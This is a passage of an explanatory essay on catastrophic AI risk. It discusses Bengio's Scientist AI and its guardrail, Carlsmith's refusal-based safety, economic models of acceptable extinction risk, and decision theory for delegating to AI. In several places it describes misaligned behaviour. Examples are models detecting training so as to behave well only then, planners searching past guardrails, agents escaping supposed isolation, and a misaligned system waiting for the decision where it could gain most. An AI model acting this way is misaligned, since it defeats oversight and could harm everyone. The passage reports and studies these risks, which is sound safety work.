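Today's language models are a less clear case for this argument, because they first learn by imitating human writing and only then from rewards. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that such systems would be catastrophic too, which is why they want governments to stop the work. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith recounts their argument, training keeps whatever inner drives happen to produce rewarded behaviour. The resulting mix of strange drives looks fine in training but produces different behaviour in a much more powerful system or in unfamiliar situations, and a superintelligence that pursued those drives to the limit would leave nothing that people value. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare this to natural selection, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who care about many other things.

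Carlsmith, who was about to start a job at Anthropic, doubts the comparison. Natural selection could not have made early humans care about genetic fitness as such, because they had no concept of it. Language models learn early on what people mean by "honesty" and "helpfulness", so training can more easily build on those ideas. He also thinks pessimists count every case of bizarre behaviour as evidence, but not the many cases where models behave well in new situations. Still, he grants that a system can understand honesty without caring about it, and expects future systems to have strange drives.

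Carlsmith's main reply is that strange drives are fatal only in a system that pursues long-term goals to the limit, and that nobody needs to build one. People could instead build systems that follow instructions and refuse certain actions, such as disabling their own off switch, regardless of the consequences. Such a system would not need to share our vision of the future, just as a bookkeeper can refuse to forge signatures without sharing her employer's. This kind of safety tolerates more error because the refusals only have to hold in the dangerous situations the system actually meets, even if they don't work as a human conscience does. Carlsmith compares this with image classifiers, which are reliable enough for many uses even though they can be fooled by pictures that would fool no human.

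The comparison is less reassuring for a planner. A classifier just labels the pictures it is given, but a planner's search may find actions that its refusals don't cover, much as the attackers found KataGo's blind spot. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem and calls it "extremely dangerous" to trust that smarter-than-human systems with strange drives will refuse power. He places his hopes mostly in systems of intermediate ability, which could help people make the next generation safe.

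### Systems that only predict

Bengio's Scientist AI would go further than Carlsmith's proposal. He introduced the design in 2025 and founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop it. LawZero treats agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the ability to act. Scientist AI is supposed to have as much intelligence as possible, no goals of its own and little ability to act.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe its core, the Predictor. Given a statement such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030", it returns a probability. The ideal answer is the Bayesian posterior,

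P(statement | data).

Calculating it would mean starting with every possible explanation of the world, giving the simpler ones more weight, and reweighting each by how well it fits the data. No computer can do this exactly, so the Predictor learns to approximate it.

A model that learns to continue human writing may pick up human drives along with human knowledge. The design therefore relabels the training data so that "Red is the best color" becomes "Yoshua Bengio said 'Red is the best color'", while measurements and proofs remain plain facts. The Predictor has to explain why people said what they said, and it must always consider that they may have said it because it is true. Users can then ask whether a drug works, instead of what people would say about it. Another component, the Explainer, suggests intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. People can inspect these statements,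 and the Predictor gives each one a probability.

Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. Rewarding it only for accuracy would still leave it able to influence events, because some forecasts make themselves true. In one of the paper's examples, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast sets the odds. If the Predictor announces a 70 per cent chance of going up, the chance becomes 70 per cent. Any forecast between 25 and 75 per cent comes true this way, so the Predictor could steer the number while being perfectly accurate.

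Bengio and colleagues use a symmetry condition to exclude most such steering. To steer the number towards 5, the Predictor would have to push it up from both 3 and −3. But nothing in the example favours up over down, so if a Predictor that satisfies the condition pushes up at 3, it must push down equally hard at −3. The condition still allows a Predictor that always pulls the number back to 0. They require the symmetry only of the training process, because a partly trained Predictor will make lopsided errors.

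Before the system releases an answer, separate code uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a set limit, the system withholds the answer. The same check can screen the actions of other AI systems. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a goal-directed system proposes installing a software patch, and the Predictor forecasts the consequences.

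The programme's main result in 2026 is a theorem about how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

Suppose we group untrained Predictors with random settings by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share in a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that a trained Predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million. The proof averages over the groups, so the result is reassuring only to the extent that R and C are small.

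Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They imagine a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies and makes 100 crucial judgements for each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call the figure illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence, but the figure is so small only because the errors are treated as independent. A single mistake in how a Predictor models what harms people could cause all 10,000 errors, and the share of Predictors that made them all might then be close to 1 per cent.

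LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the chance of a dangerous Predictor extremely small under the stated conditions, but nobody can yet calculate C or R. Finding many dangerous Predictors would show that R is large, but failing to find them would not prove that it is small. The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes. An honest Predictor with too little data or computing power can still be wrong, so Scientist AI would still be fallible, though it would have no motive to hide its errors.

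LawZero has also published an experiment in which its researchers disturbed the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen language models at one sentence of a text, then asked the models which sentence it was. The models often answered with perfect accuracy. Some could also learn to distinguish a kind of disturbance that developers use in training from one they sometimes use when running a model. A model might therefore be able to detect when it is in training, which would help a deceptive model behave well only then. The experiment does not test Scientist AI, which has yet to be demonstrated. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other AI systems.

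A finished Scientist AI could provide forecasts, scientific hypotheses and warnings about other systems. It would also be easy to build into a goal-seeking system. Someone could write a program that generates plans, uses the Predictor to find the one most likely to succeed, carries it out and repeats. Bengio noted that Auto-GPT, an early program of this sort, showed how to make language models with little or no agency pursue goals. The theorem does not cover such programs. The guardrail should block harmful plans, but a program that keeps searching will tend to find some that it misses. If the guardrail misses one harmful plan in 1,000 and its errors are independent, a program that proposes 1,000 harmful plans has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

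The design's safety also makes it somewhat less useful. Withholding an answer is safe only if doing nothing is safe, and a grid operator who gets no answer during a storm still has to act. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying that the guardrail must be "at least as smart" as the system it monitors, so somebody would have to pay for training on the scale of the leading models to get a system that cannot act by itself.

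### Narrow tools

A narrow tool does one kind of job, such as forecasting demand for electricity. Such a tool can far surpass people, as KataGo does at Go. Shah suggested tools that translate the internal activity of neural networks into human concepts, which might reveal what a more general system is planning. Yudkowsky replied that people would then have better evidence that the system was planning to kill them, but no way to stop it. Shah thought people could use such evidence to train the system differently.

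A tool of this kind doesn't need goals because its user supplies them, but the user's goals may be dangerous. When Shah's summary suggested that narrow AI could save the world but not destroy it, Ngo objected that plenty of people would be willing to use it for things that could destroy the world. Tools also tend to take on more tasks. A program that predicts the results of experiments becomes more useful if it can choose the next experiment, and more useful still if it can order the materials and keep going until it finds a cure. Its makers might still call it a narrow tool for biology, even though it now plans towards a goal.

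Grace notes that a system without goals might do almost the same mental work as a goal-seeking one, but someone has to decide what needs doing and ask for it. That is easy for a problem like predicting next week's electricity demand, but much harder when nobody knows how to divide the problem into parts. Yudkowsky argued that if modest uses of AI, such as literature reviews, could save the world, people should already be paying humans at least $50 million to do that work. This test is a good check on vague optimism, but it doesn't account for how much cheaper and faster AI might make the work.

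### Collections of limited services

In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler suggested that superhuman AI could consist of many services instead of a single agent. Each service would do a limited job with limited time and resources, and some would help develop new services. A power company might use one service to forecast demand, another to draft schedules and a third to check them for faults. Together, the services could cover as wide a range of work as one general system, and none would need a long-term goal.

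A collection of AI services might still behave as if it had a goal. Bengio compares AI with corporations, whose employees mostly do limited jobs without seeing the overall effect. The corporation can still pursue profit, exploit loopholes and lobby to change the laws that restrain it. Services that people connect in a loop and judge by a single measure of success could do something similar. Keeping services apart may also be difficult, as OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents showed. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether several services would be safe together, even if each were a safe Predictor.

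Drexler's approach gives up less ability than using a few narrow tools, but it is slower if people check the results passed between services. A competitor could save time by removing any of these checks. If Grace is right that buyers will accept too much goal-seeking because others bear part of the harm, the services will stay limited only if someone has the power to keep them limited.

### Smarter people

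People could also leave AI weaker and try to raise human intelligence, for example by selecting embryos or connecting brains to computers. Smarter people could check longer plans, make better use of narrow tools and do some of the research that others hope to get from AI.

Smarter people would be goal-seekers even if nobody acted on their advice, because people already have goals. Grace thinks humans are already enough like maximisers "to be alarming", and greater intelligence would not guarantee good character. But smarter people's values would probably stay within the human range, they could not copy themselves onto thousands of computers, and they would depend on other people for almost everything. Carlsmith observes that humans generally resist being killed or brainwashed but are not trying to wipe out humanity.

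The main drawback is time. A child born in 2028 will turn 20 in 2048, and it may take several generations of selection to produce people far beyond today's best scientists. Even they would take in information much more slowly than a computer, and Bengio notes that the human brain runs on about 12 watts. People who relied on this route alone would wait decades for cures that a superhuman AI might find much sooner.

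## How much risk could the benefits justify?

People would die while waiting decades for cures. Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. A superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths if it worked as intended, but it might also kill everyone. Economists and philosophers have tried to calculate the highest risk of extinction that the benefits could justify. Their answers range from almost zero to 97 per cent, mostly because they disagree about what counts as a benefit and for whom.

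### Wealth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines a society that must choose how many years, T, to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption by g, say 10 per cent, but has a probability δ, say 1 per cent, of killing everybody. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of exp(gT), and the chance that anyone is still alive is exp(−δT).

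The best choice depends on how much people value extra consumption once they are already rich. Jones uses a standard utility function, which turns consumption c into a measure of how good life is:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c if γ = 1.

Death has a utility of zero, and the constant ū makes life better than death. The number γ measures both how quickly extra consumption loses its value and how averse people are to risk. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If γ is 2 or more, utility approaches a ceiling of ū as consumption grows.

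Jones then needs a value for a year of life. A typical American figure is $250,000, about six times what an average person consumes in a year. This ratio, v, rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for another dollar. One more year of AI adds 10 per cent to consumption and brings a 1 per cent chance of dying, a loss worth v times consumption. So the society should continue as long as 0.10 is greater than 0.01 × v, and stop when v reaches 10.

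If γ is 1, v rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow 55-fold for v to rise from 6 to 10. That takes 40 years, over which the chance of extinction adds up to 33 per cent. If γ is 2, v reaches 10 once consumption has grown by 57 per cent, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4 per cent risk. If γ is 3, the society should stop after 2.4 years, with a risk of 2 per cent.

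The result is just as sensitive to the yearly risk. If the risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the society should stop when v reaches 5. Since v is already 6, the society should never start, even if γ is 1. Jones says he made up both risk figures, and nobody knows enough about AI to choose between them.

In a second model, society chooses once between adopting AI, with a one-off chance of extinction, and doing without it for ever. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

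| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited wealth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Even unlimited wealth justifies so little risk in the lower rows because utility has a ceiling. If γ is 2 and we set today's consumption at 1, utility today is 6 and the ceiling is 7. If life would never improve without AI, going from 6 to 7 would be worth a risk of at most 1 in 7. But ordinary growth would eventually provide much of that gain without AI, which halves the maximum risk to 1 in 14, or 7.1 per cent.

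Longer lives raise the acceptable risk again. The ceiling limits how good each year can be, but a second century of life is still worth about as much as the first. Jones reduces the weight of later years by a combined 2 per cent a year without AI, and by 1.5 per cent with the lower death rate. A constant stream of good years is then worth 1/0.02 = 50 without AI and 1/0.015 = 67 with it, so a risk of up to 25 per cent would be worth taking even if nobody became any richer.

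In earlier work, Jones argued that societies may do well to slow growth as they get richer, or to steer research towards saving lives. According to Bostrom, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that faster growth might make humanity safer in the long run. He thought people might now be rich enough to build doomsday technologies but too poor to spend heavily on protection, so growth would shorten the dangerous period. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman found that delaying a technology can be best when its harms are hard to reverse. Jones's later model leaves out delay, although he notes that waiting may be better if the risk can be lowered first.

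### Life-years against extinction

Bostrom measures both sides in years of life. He rejects the comparison between superintelligence and Russian roulette, and prefers to compare it with risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that after a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as

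(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below 97 per cent. If people could expect only 60 years after the launch, the same test gives (1 − x) · 60 > 40, so x must be below 33 per cent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the limit would be 67 per cent.

This test only compares launching now with never launching, so passing it does not make it wise to launch now. A patient who would be right to accept surgery might still be better off waiting for a more skilful surgeon. Bostrom also calculates how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. The table gives the best delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for a launch that would have a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone if it happened today. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

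| Assumption added | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | Launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Later years count for less, by 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Each extra year of life adds less value | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

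All four versions roughly agree if safety research works quickly, because a long wait soon becomes unnecessary. If it works slowly, the best delay varies between zero and 29 years, depending on assumptions unrelated to AI. The launches are also risky by most standards. In the bottom row, with the risk falling by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when there is still a 21 per cent chance that everyone will die.

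Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a finished system to study. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then at 25 per cent for a year, and more slowly after that. The best pause before deployment in such scenarios usually lasts between a few months and a few years. It can even be worth finishing the system sooner so that this productive period starts earlier. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also finds that a developer who does not know the risk but can run tests does better by basing the deployment date on the results than by fixing it in advance.

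This advice assumes that a developer can finish a system without using it. If the developer uses it internally first, as Anthropic does, a pause before release might begin after the dangerous use has started.

The models' results also depend on what medicine could achieve without superintelligence. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that would cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. People could then wait 50 years for a safer launch and lose fewer lives than they would by waiting ten years at today's death rates. If narrow tools or a Scientist AI could help find such a treatment, they would weaken the case for rushing to build more dangerous AI.

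Bostrom says that his calculations do not by themselves support any particular policy. They count only people who are alive now, and they assume that someone can freely choose the launch date. He warns that in practice, a badly designed pause could push research into secret or military projects, or become a permanent ban. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he added that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, or the one he holds overall.

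### One launch, two answers

An example with invented numbers shows how much the answer depends on who is counted. Suppose a launch today would have a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and this risk, p, falls by 10 per cent a year, which is a continuous rate r of about 0.105.

Suppose first that only the survival of the species matters. Other dangers, such as war and pandemics, have a chance h of 0.1 per cent a year of ending humanity, and a successful launch would remove them. The chance that humanity survives both a wait of t years and the launch is

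exp(−ht) · (1 − p).

Another year of waiting lowers the launch risk by about r · p. It also exposes humanity to the other dangers, which matters only if the launch would have succeeded, so the cost is h · (1 − p). The best time to launch is when the two are equal:

r · p = h · (1 − p), so p = h / (r + h).

This comes to about 0.9 per cent, and the risk takes a little over 22 years to fall that far.

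Now suppose that only the life-years of people alive today matter. With Bostrom's figures, their yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. Their average remaining life is

(1 − exp(−m₀t)) / m₀ + exp(−m₀t) · (1 − p) / m₁,

where the first term counts the years before the launch and the second the years after it. This is highest when its rate of change is zero, which gives

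p = (m₀ − m₁) / (r + m₀).

This comes to about 19 per cent. The risk is already below that, so the launch should happen at once.

We can check this with a one-year delay. It would cut the launch risk by about one percentage point, worth about 15 years of life per person, and would also give everyone about one more ordinary year. But 2.5 per cent of people would die during the wait, each losing a 90 per cent chance of living another 1,400 years. That is an average loss of about 31 years per person, twice the gain.

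| | Launch at once | Wait 22 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that humanity survives | 90% | 97% |
| Average remaining life of people alive now | 1,260 years | About 810 years |
| Share of them who die before the launch | None | 43% |

The calculations use the same risk and the same rate of progress, so better evidence about AI would not make their results agree. A compromise may still require only a fairly small sacrifice. If people alive now gave up a tenth of their expected years for the sake of later generations, they could wait about six and a half years, which would halve the risk to 5 per cent.

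Caring about the species does not always mean waiting for decades. If the other dangers were ten times greater, at 1 per cent a year, the best wait would be about 16 months.

### Future people

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom's paper, partly because it leaves out people not yet born. He finds this strange from a philosopher whose earlier work drew attention to the vast number of people who might live in the far future. The essay *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* traces the idea that extinction carries extraordinary moral weight to Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Häggström thinks Bostrom can always say he was only working out what one view implies, but that Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing that half of the analysis first.

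In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom answered similar complaints by saying that ethics may be too complicated to analyse all at once, and that he had written several papers on the other half. One critic responded that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on faint hopes of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Another participant defended Bostrom's approach, arguing that most people show little concern for the distant future. As evidence, the participant cited people having fewer children than ever, their continued burning of cheap fossil fuels, and a survey in which respondents did not rate extinction as uniquely bad when asked about it plainly.

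The critic accepted that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but thought they still care. Suppose everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily to the end. The critic was confident that almost any politician would call this a catastrophe, even though nobody would die early. The example is useful because it separates the end of humanity from the deaths of individuals. If the end of humanity matters at all in itself, Bostrom's limits are too high, though the example doesn't show by how much.

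In Jones's model, giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on what AI brings. If it brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as those generations count for more, because the gamble endangers them all. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent, because all those generations would live longer too. The second result assumes that the only alternative to AI now is no AI ever. If people could launch a safer system 22 years later, almost every future generation would get the same long lives, so there would be no reason to take a 90 per cent risk for their sake.

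### Consent and fairness

Häggström also doubts that Bostrom's calculation reflects what living people want. He expects that most would find it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. One reader of his essay replied that good thousand-year lives for everyone would be well worth a 1 per cent risk of extinction, and warned him not to assume he would win a referendum. Neither had evidence about what the public would say. Bostrom allows for some of this caution. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them, so his later models give each extra year less value.

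Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares AI companies to a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, and the driver, unlike the companies, asks first. The comparison is a little unfair, since Bostrom's patient stands to gain far more than five minutes. But the patient decides only for himself, whereas anyone launching such an AI would be deciding for eight billion people, including healthy children who could easily wait for better odds.

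Häggström accepts that letting each person veto a launch would amount to banning it, and he would settle for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He calls it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent. Bostrom argues in defence that an analysis of the trade-offs can help whoever ought to decide, just as it helps a patient. This is reasonable up to a point, but most people have no power to reject an AI company's calculation as a patient can reject a doctor's.

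The gains and losses would also fall unevenly. Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. He thinks this is a reason to launch sooner if policy gives priority to the worst off. Jones likewise expects poorer people to accept more risk, because extra consumption is worth more to them. This argument holds only if the benefits reach them. Both models assume that everyone who survives lives longer, but many poor people today die of diseases that doctors already know how to cure.

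Jones's model also doesn't distinguish between the certain death of a tenth of the population and a 1 in 10 chance that everybody dies. Each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people think the two are different, which could justify a stricter limit on the risk of extinction. If a tenth of the population died, the survivors could have children and rebuild. Accepting those deaths in exchange for longer lives would still be horrifying, and anyone who would refuse to do so should be wary of accepting a 1 in 10 chance of extinction.

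### What other industries tolerate

Regulators of other dangerous technologies accept far smaller risks. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of less than one serious accident to a reactor's core in 10,000 years of operation, and less than one large early release of radioactive material in 100,000 years. Aviation regulators in America and Europe expect any type of failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. In Britain, under safety guidance first written for nuclear power, an industry may normally expose a member of the public to at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. Launching an AI reasoner with a 10 per cent risk of causing human extinction would expose each person to 1,000 times that yearly limit.

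These standards apply to risks that a company imposes on people who may gain very little, and patients often accept much worse odds. The comparison with surgery has some force because the death rate in Bostrom's model, even without AI, is 250 times the British limit. On the other hand, people can learn from nuclear accidents. After a tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima in 2011, regulators around the world reviewed their own plants. Nobody would be left to learn from an extinction, so there is a case for a stricter standard than in nuclear power. Engineers can also estimate the risk of a crash partly from long records of how pumps and engines fail, but no such records exist for superintelligence.

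It is hard to say how strict the standard should be. Häggström calculates that a one in a million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, a huge toll for one product. Counting the 10¹⁶ people who might live on Earth in future raises that to ten billion. But he does not think such calculations settle the question. With more extravagant assumptions about future populations, even a probability of 10⁻³⁰ would imply trillions of expected deaths, and he suspects that crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe.

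The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that each person should name the highest chance of extinction they would accept in return for AI's benefits, which he calls their "Faust parameter". His own is 2 per cent, partly because he hopes AI would protect people from other dangers. Häggström does not give his own figure, but points out that the limit cannot apply separately to each new model. If every release carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Any limit would have to cover the whole effort to build such systems, and several companies would have to share it.

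### How likely is catastrophe?

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some participants how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and the median answer was 5 per cent. They asked others how likely this was to happen because people could not control AI, and the median was 10 per cent. The second figure should be lower, because losing control of AI is only one way this could happen. Since it was higher, many researchers evidently had no settled number in mind.

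In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records on questions that are settled within a few years, debated such risks for months. The median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. The debate did little to close the gap. It is unclear how far superforecasters' skill extends to events without precedent.

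Prominent individuals differ even more. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in late 2024 that there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", which is a vaguer outcome than extinction. Häggström puts the current risk well into double digits, and Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods. Sceptics such as LeCun and Prescod-Weinstein are at the other extreme.

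The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can count past car crashes, and an astronomer can calculate the path of an asteroid, but nobody has a record of past AI extinctions or a theory that predicts them. Even a good theory may leave doubts. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists examined whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. The test went ahead although some doubt remained. Häggström quotes the last sentence of the physicists' report, where they called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was so complex.

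This uncertainty doesn't automatically favour either side, since people who can't estimate the risk still have to decide whether to build. Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a system. Someone in Bostrom's position could reply that ageing is certain to kill people, so those who want to delay must justify that too. But launching too early is harder to correct than waiting too long. Many people who could have lived will die if the delay is too long, but the survivors can still launch, whereas a premature launch may leave nobody to learn from the mistake.

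The published estimates also do not quite fit models of when to launch, which require the chance of disaster if somebody launches a particular system on a particular day. Most forecasts cover decades and account for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence or that safety research succeeds first. A forecaster could therefore give a 3 per cent chance of extinction by 2100 and still think that a launch tomorrow would probably kill everyone.

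With that warning, we can use some of these estimates as the risk of launching today in the invented example. A superforecaster with an estimate of 0.38 per cent would launch at once, whether only people now alive counted or only the species did. An AI researcher with an estimate of 5 per cent would launch at once in the first case but wait 16 years in the second. Someone with an estimate of 25 per cent would wait almost three years in the first case and about 31 years in the second.

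## When is it rational to let a better but fallible reasoner decide?

Most choices about relying on AI are much smaller than whether to launch a superintelligence. A power company might ask whether to let a system choose which power stations run tonight, or every night. People already face such choices with human experts. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, point out that people let financial advisers invest for them despite disliking the fees, and rely on doctors who spend less time on each case than the patient would like. The expert's competence makes up for the difference in interests, so delegation doesn't require perfect alignment.

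Trust in doctors also depends on licences, colleagues and courts, and a bad doctor usually harms one patient at a time. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, argue that anyone who delegates to AI should likewise settle who has authority, who is responsible and where the agent's role ends. That matters most when an AI passes parts of its task to other AIs.

### Trusting an agent with any problem

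Herrmann and colleagues model a person who can either make a decision herself or let an agent, such as an AI, decide for her. Whether she should delegate depends on three things she is uncertain about: how closely the agent's values match hers, how accurate its beliefs are, and its reach, which affects the problems it will face and the options it will have.

Suppose first that the agent shares her values and faces the same problems. A theorem from 2021 says that she should be willing to give it any decision at all if, and only if, she totally trusts it. This means that

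E[X | the agent expects X to be at least t] ≥ t

for every quantity X and every number t. If she learns that the agent expects a plan to be worth at least 100, for example, she must expect at least 100 herself.

An agent can reason far better than she does and still fail this test. The planner that compared 1,000 worthless plans for the power grid fails it, because its estimate that one of them is worth 3 gives her no reason to expect a value above 0. KataGo fails it for anyone who knows that it misjudges ring-shaped groups of stones.

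Herrmann and colleagues then allow the agent's values to differ from hers. They prove that she should let it make every decision only if, whenever she would prefer one action to another after learning what it believes and wants, the agent would too. This condition is close to perfect alignment. The proof assumes that both have consistent beliefs and maximise expected utility, and that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values. Herrmann and colleagues think such broad delegation is even harder to justify for real AI systems, which are messier and harder to understand.

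The condition is so strict because it fails if the agent would handle even one problem worse. No human expert would meet it either. The theorem is therefore a good reason to doubt proposals to hand over strategy as a whole on the grounds that the system is usually better, but it gives little reason to oppose delegating particular kinds of decisions.

### Trusting an agent with one kind of problem

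Suppose Alice thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of rain, and somebody will offer her a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. She could let a forecaster decide whether to buy it. She knows he is underconfident: he says 60 per cent when it is certain to rain and 40 per cent when it is certain not to. At a price of 50 cents, he buys only when it will rain. At 90 cents he never buys, so he misses some certain profits, but Alice wouldn't have bought either. Whatever the price, leaving the decision to him is at least as good as deciding alone. Yet she doesn't totally trust him, since she would sometimes overrule him if she heard his forecast.

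Delegation can also be right when values differ. In another example from Herrmann and colleagues, a box is equally likely to contain a loss of $400 or a gain of $25, $100 or $225. Opening it loses $12.50 on average, so Alice would leave it closed. Bob can find out one amount the box does not contain, but he judges each amount by its square root, so a $400 loss counts as only 20 to him and a $225 gain as 15.

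If Bob rules out the $400 loss, he opens the box, and Alice gains $117 on average. If he rules out the $25 gain, he also opens it, but she loses $25 on average. As long as he leaves the box closed when he is indifferent, he earns her about $23 per box overall, compared with $29 if he shared her values. His misalignment costs her $6, but she should still hire him for $20. Herrmann and colleagues set his fee at $50 and conclude that she should delegate, but the score they give for Bob matches his results before the fee is subtracted. A $50 fee is more than even a perfectly aligned Bob would earn her.

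Bob can be worth hiring for his access to better options, even if he and Alice think alike. Suppose Alice meets three kinds of box equally often, worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average if she opens them. She leaves the third kind closed and averages 0.67 per box. Bob has the same beliefs and values, but he also has access to boxes worth 2.5 and 5. If he meets all five kinds equally often, he averages 1.90 per box, so he could charge Alice 1 per box and still be worth hiring. Herrmann and colleagues note that even an agent who wanted to harm Alice could be worth hiring, if his worst option were better for her than her best one.

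A reasoner's greater reach can just as easily make delegation a mistake. Suppose Bob also comes across a sixth kind of box, which always loses 1,000, and he opens it by accident one time in a hundred. His average falls to −0.08, and Alice would do better alone, even though Bob is as well-meaning as before and almost always right about the new box. An AI system's extra options might include ways of manipulating people that no human adviser has, or automated negotiations with very high stakes.

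### Why reach can matter more than accuracy

Suppose a person makes mistakes in 20 per cent of cases, a system makes them in 5 per cent, and each ordinary mistake costs 1. There is also a probability q that the system is misaligned, in which case it causes a loss of L. The person's expected loss is 0.20 and the system's is

(1 − q) · 0.05 + q · L.

It makes sense to delegate if this is less than 0.20, which means that

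q · (L − 0.05) < 0.15.

The table shows how high q can be, and how much it would help if the system never made an ordinary mistake.

| Loss if the system is misaligned | Highest q if it errs in 5% of cases | Highest q if it never errs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.0015% | 0.002% |

Making the system perfectly accurate raises the acceptable chance of misalignment by only a third, while limiting its reach so that it can lose 10 instead of 10,000 raises it a thousandfold. Better accuracy can prevent a further loss of at most 0.05 per decision, but there is almost no limit to the harm a system with great reach might do. The same applies to mistakes by an aligned system if some of them do great harm.

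Delegating many decisions can justify more risk than delegating one, because the avoided mistakes add up. Over 1,000 decisions, the system avoids 150 ordinary mistakes. If a misaligned system could cause a loss of 10,000 only once during those decisions, q could be as high as 1.5 per cent. But a system that makes more decisions usually gains more control. If running every power station for three years let it cause a loss of ten million, the limit would fall back to 0.0015 per cent. Good results on the first 999 decisions would not show that the system was aligned, because a misaligned system might wait for the decision where it could gain most.

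People can also be wrong about a system's reach, as the break-ins during Anthropic's misconfigured tests showed.

### Limiting what the AI can see

Limits can also stop a better-informed agent from doing something useful. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) analyses this trade-off for someone who doesn't know how likely each situation is, and recommends the limits that minimise the largest possible regret.

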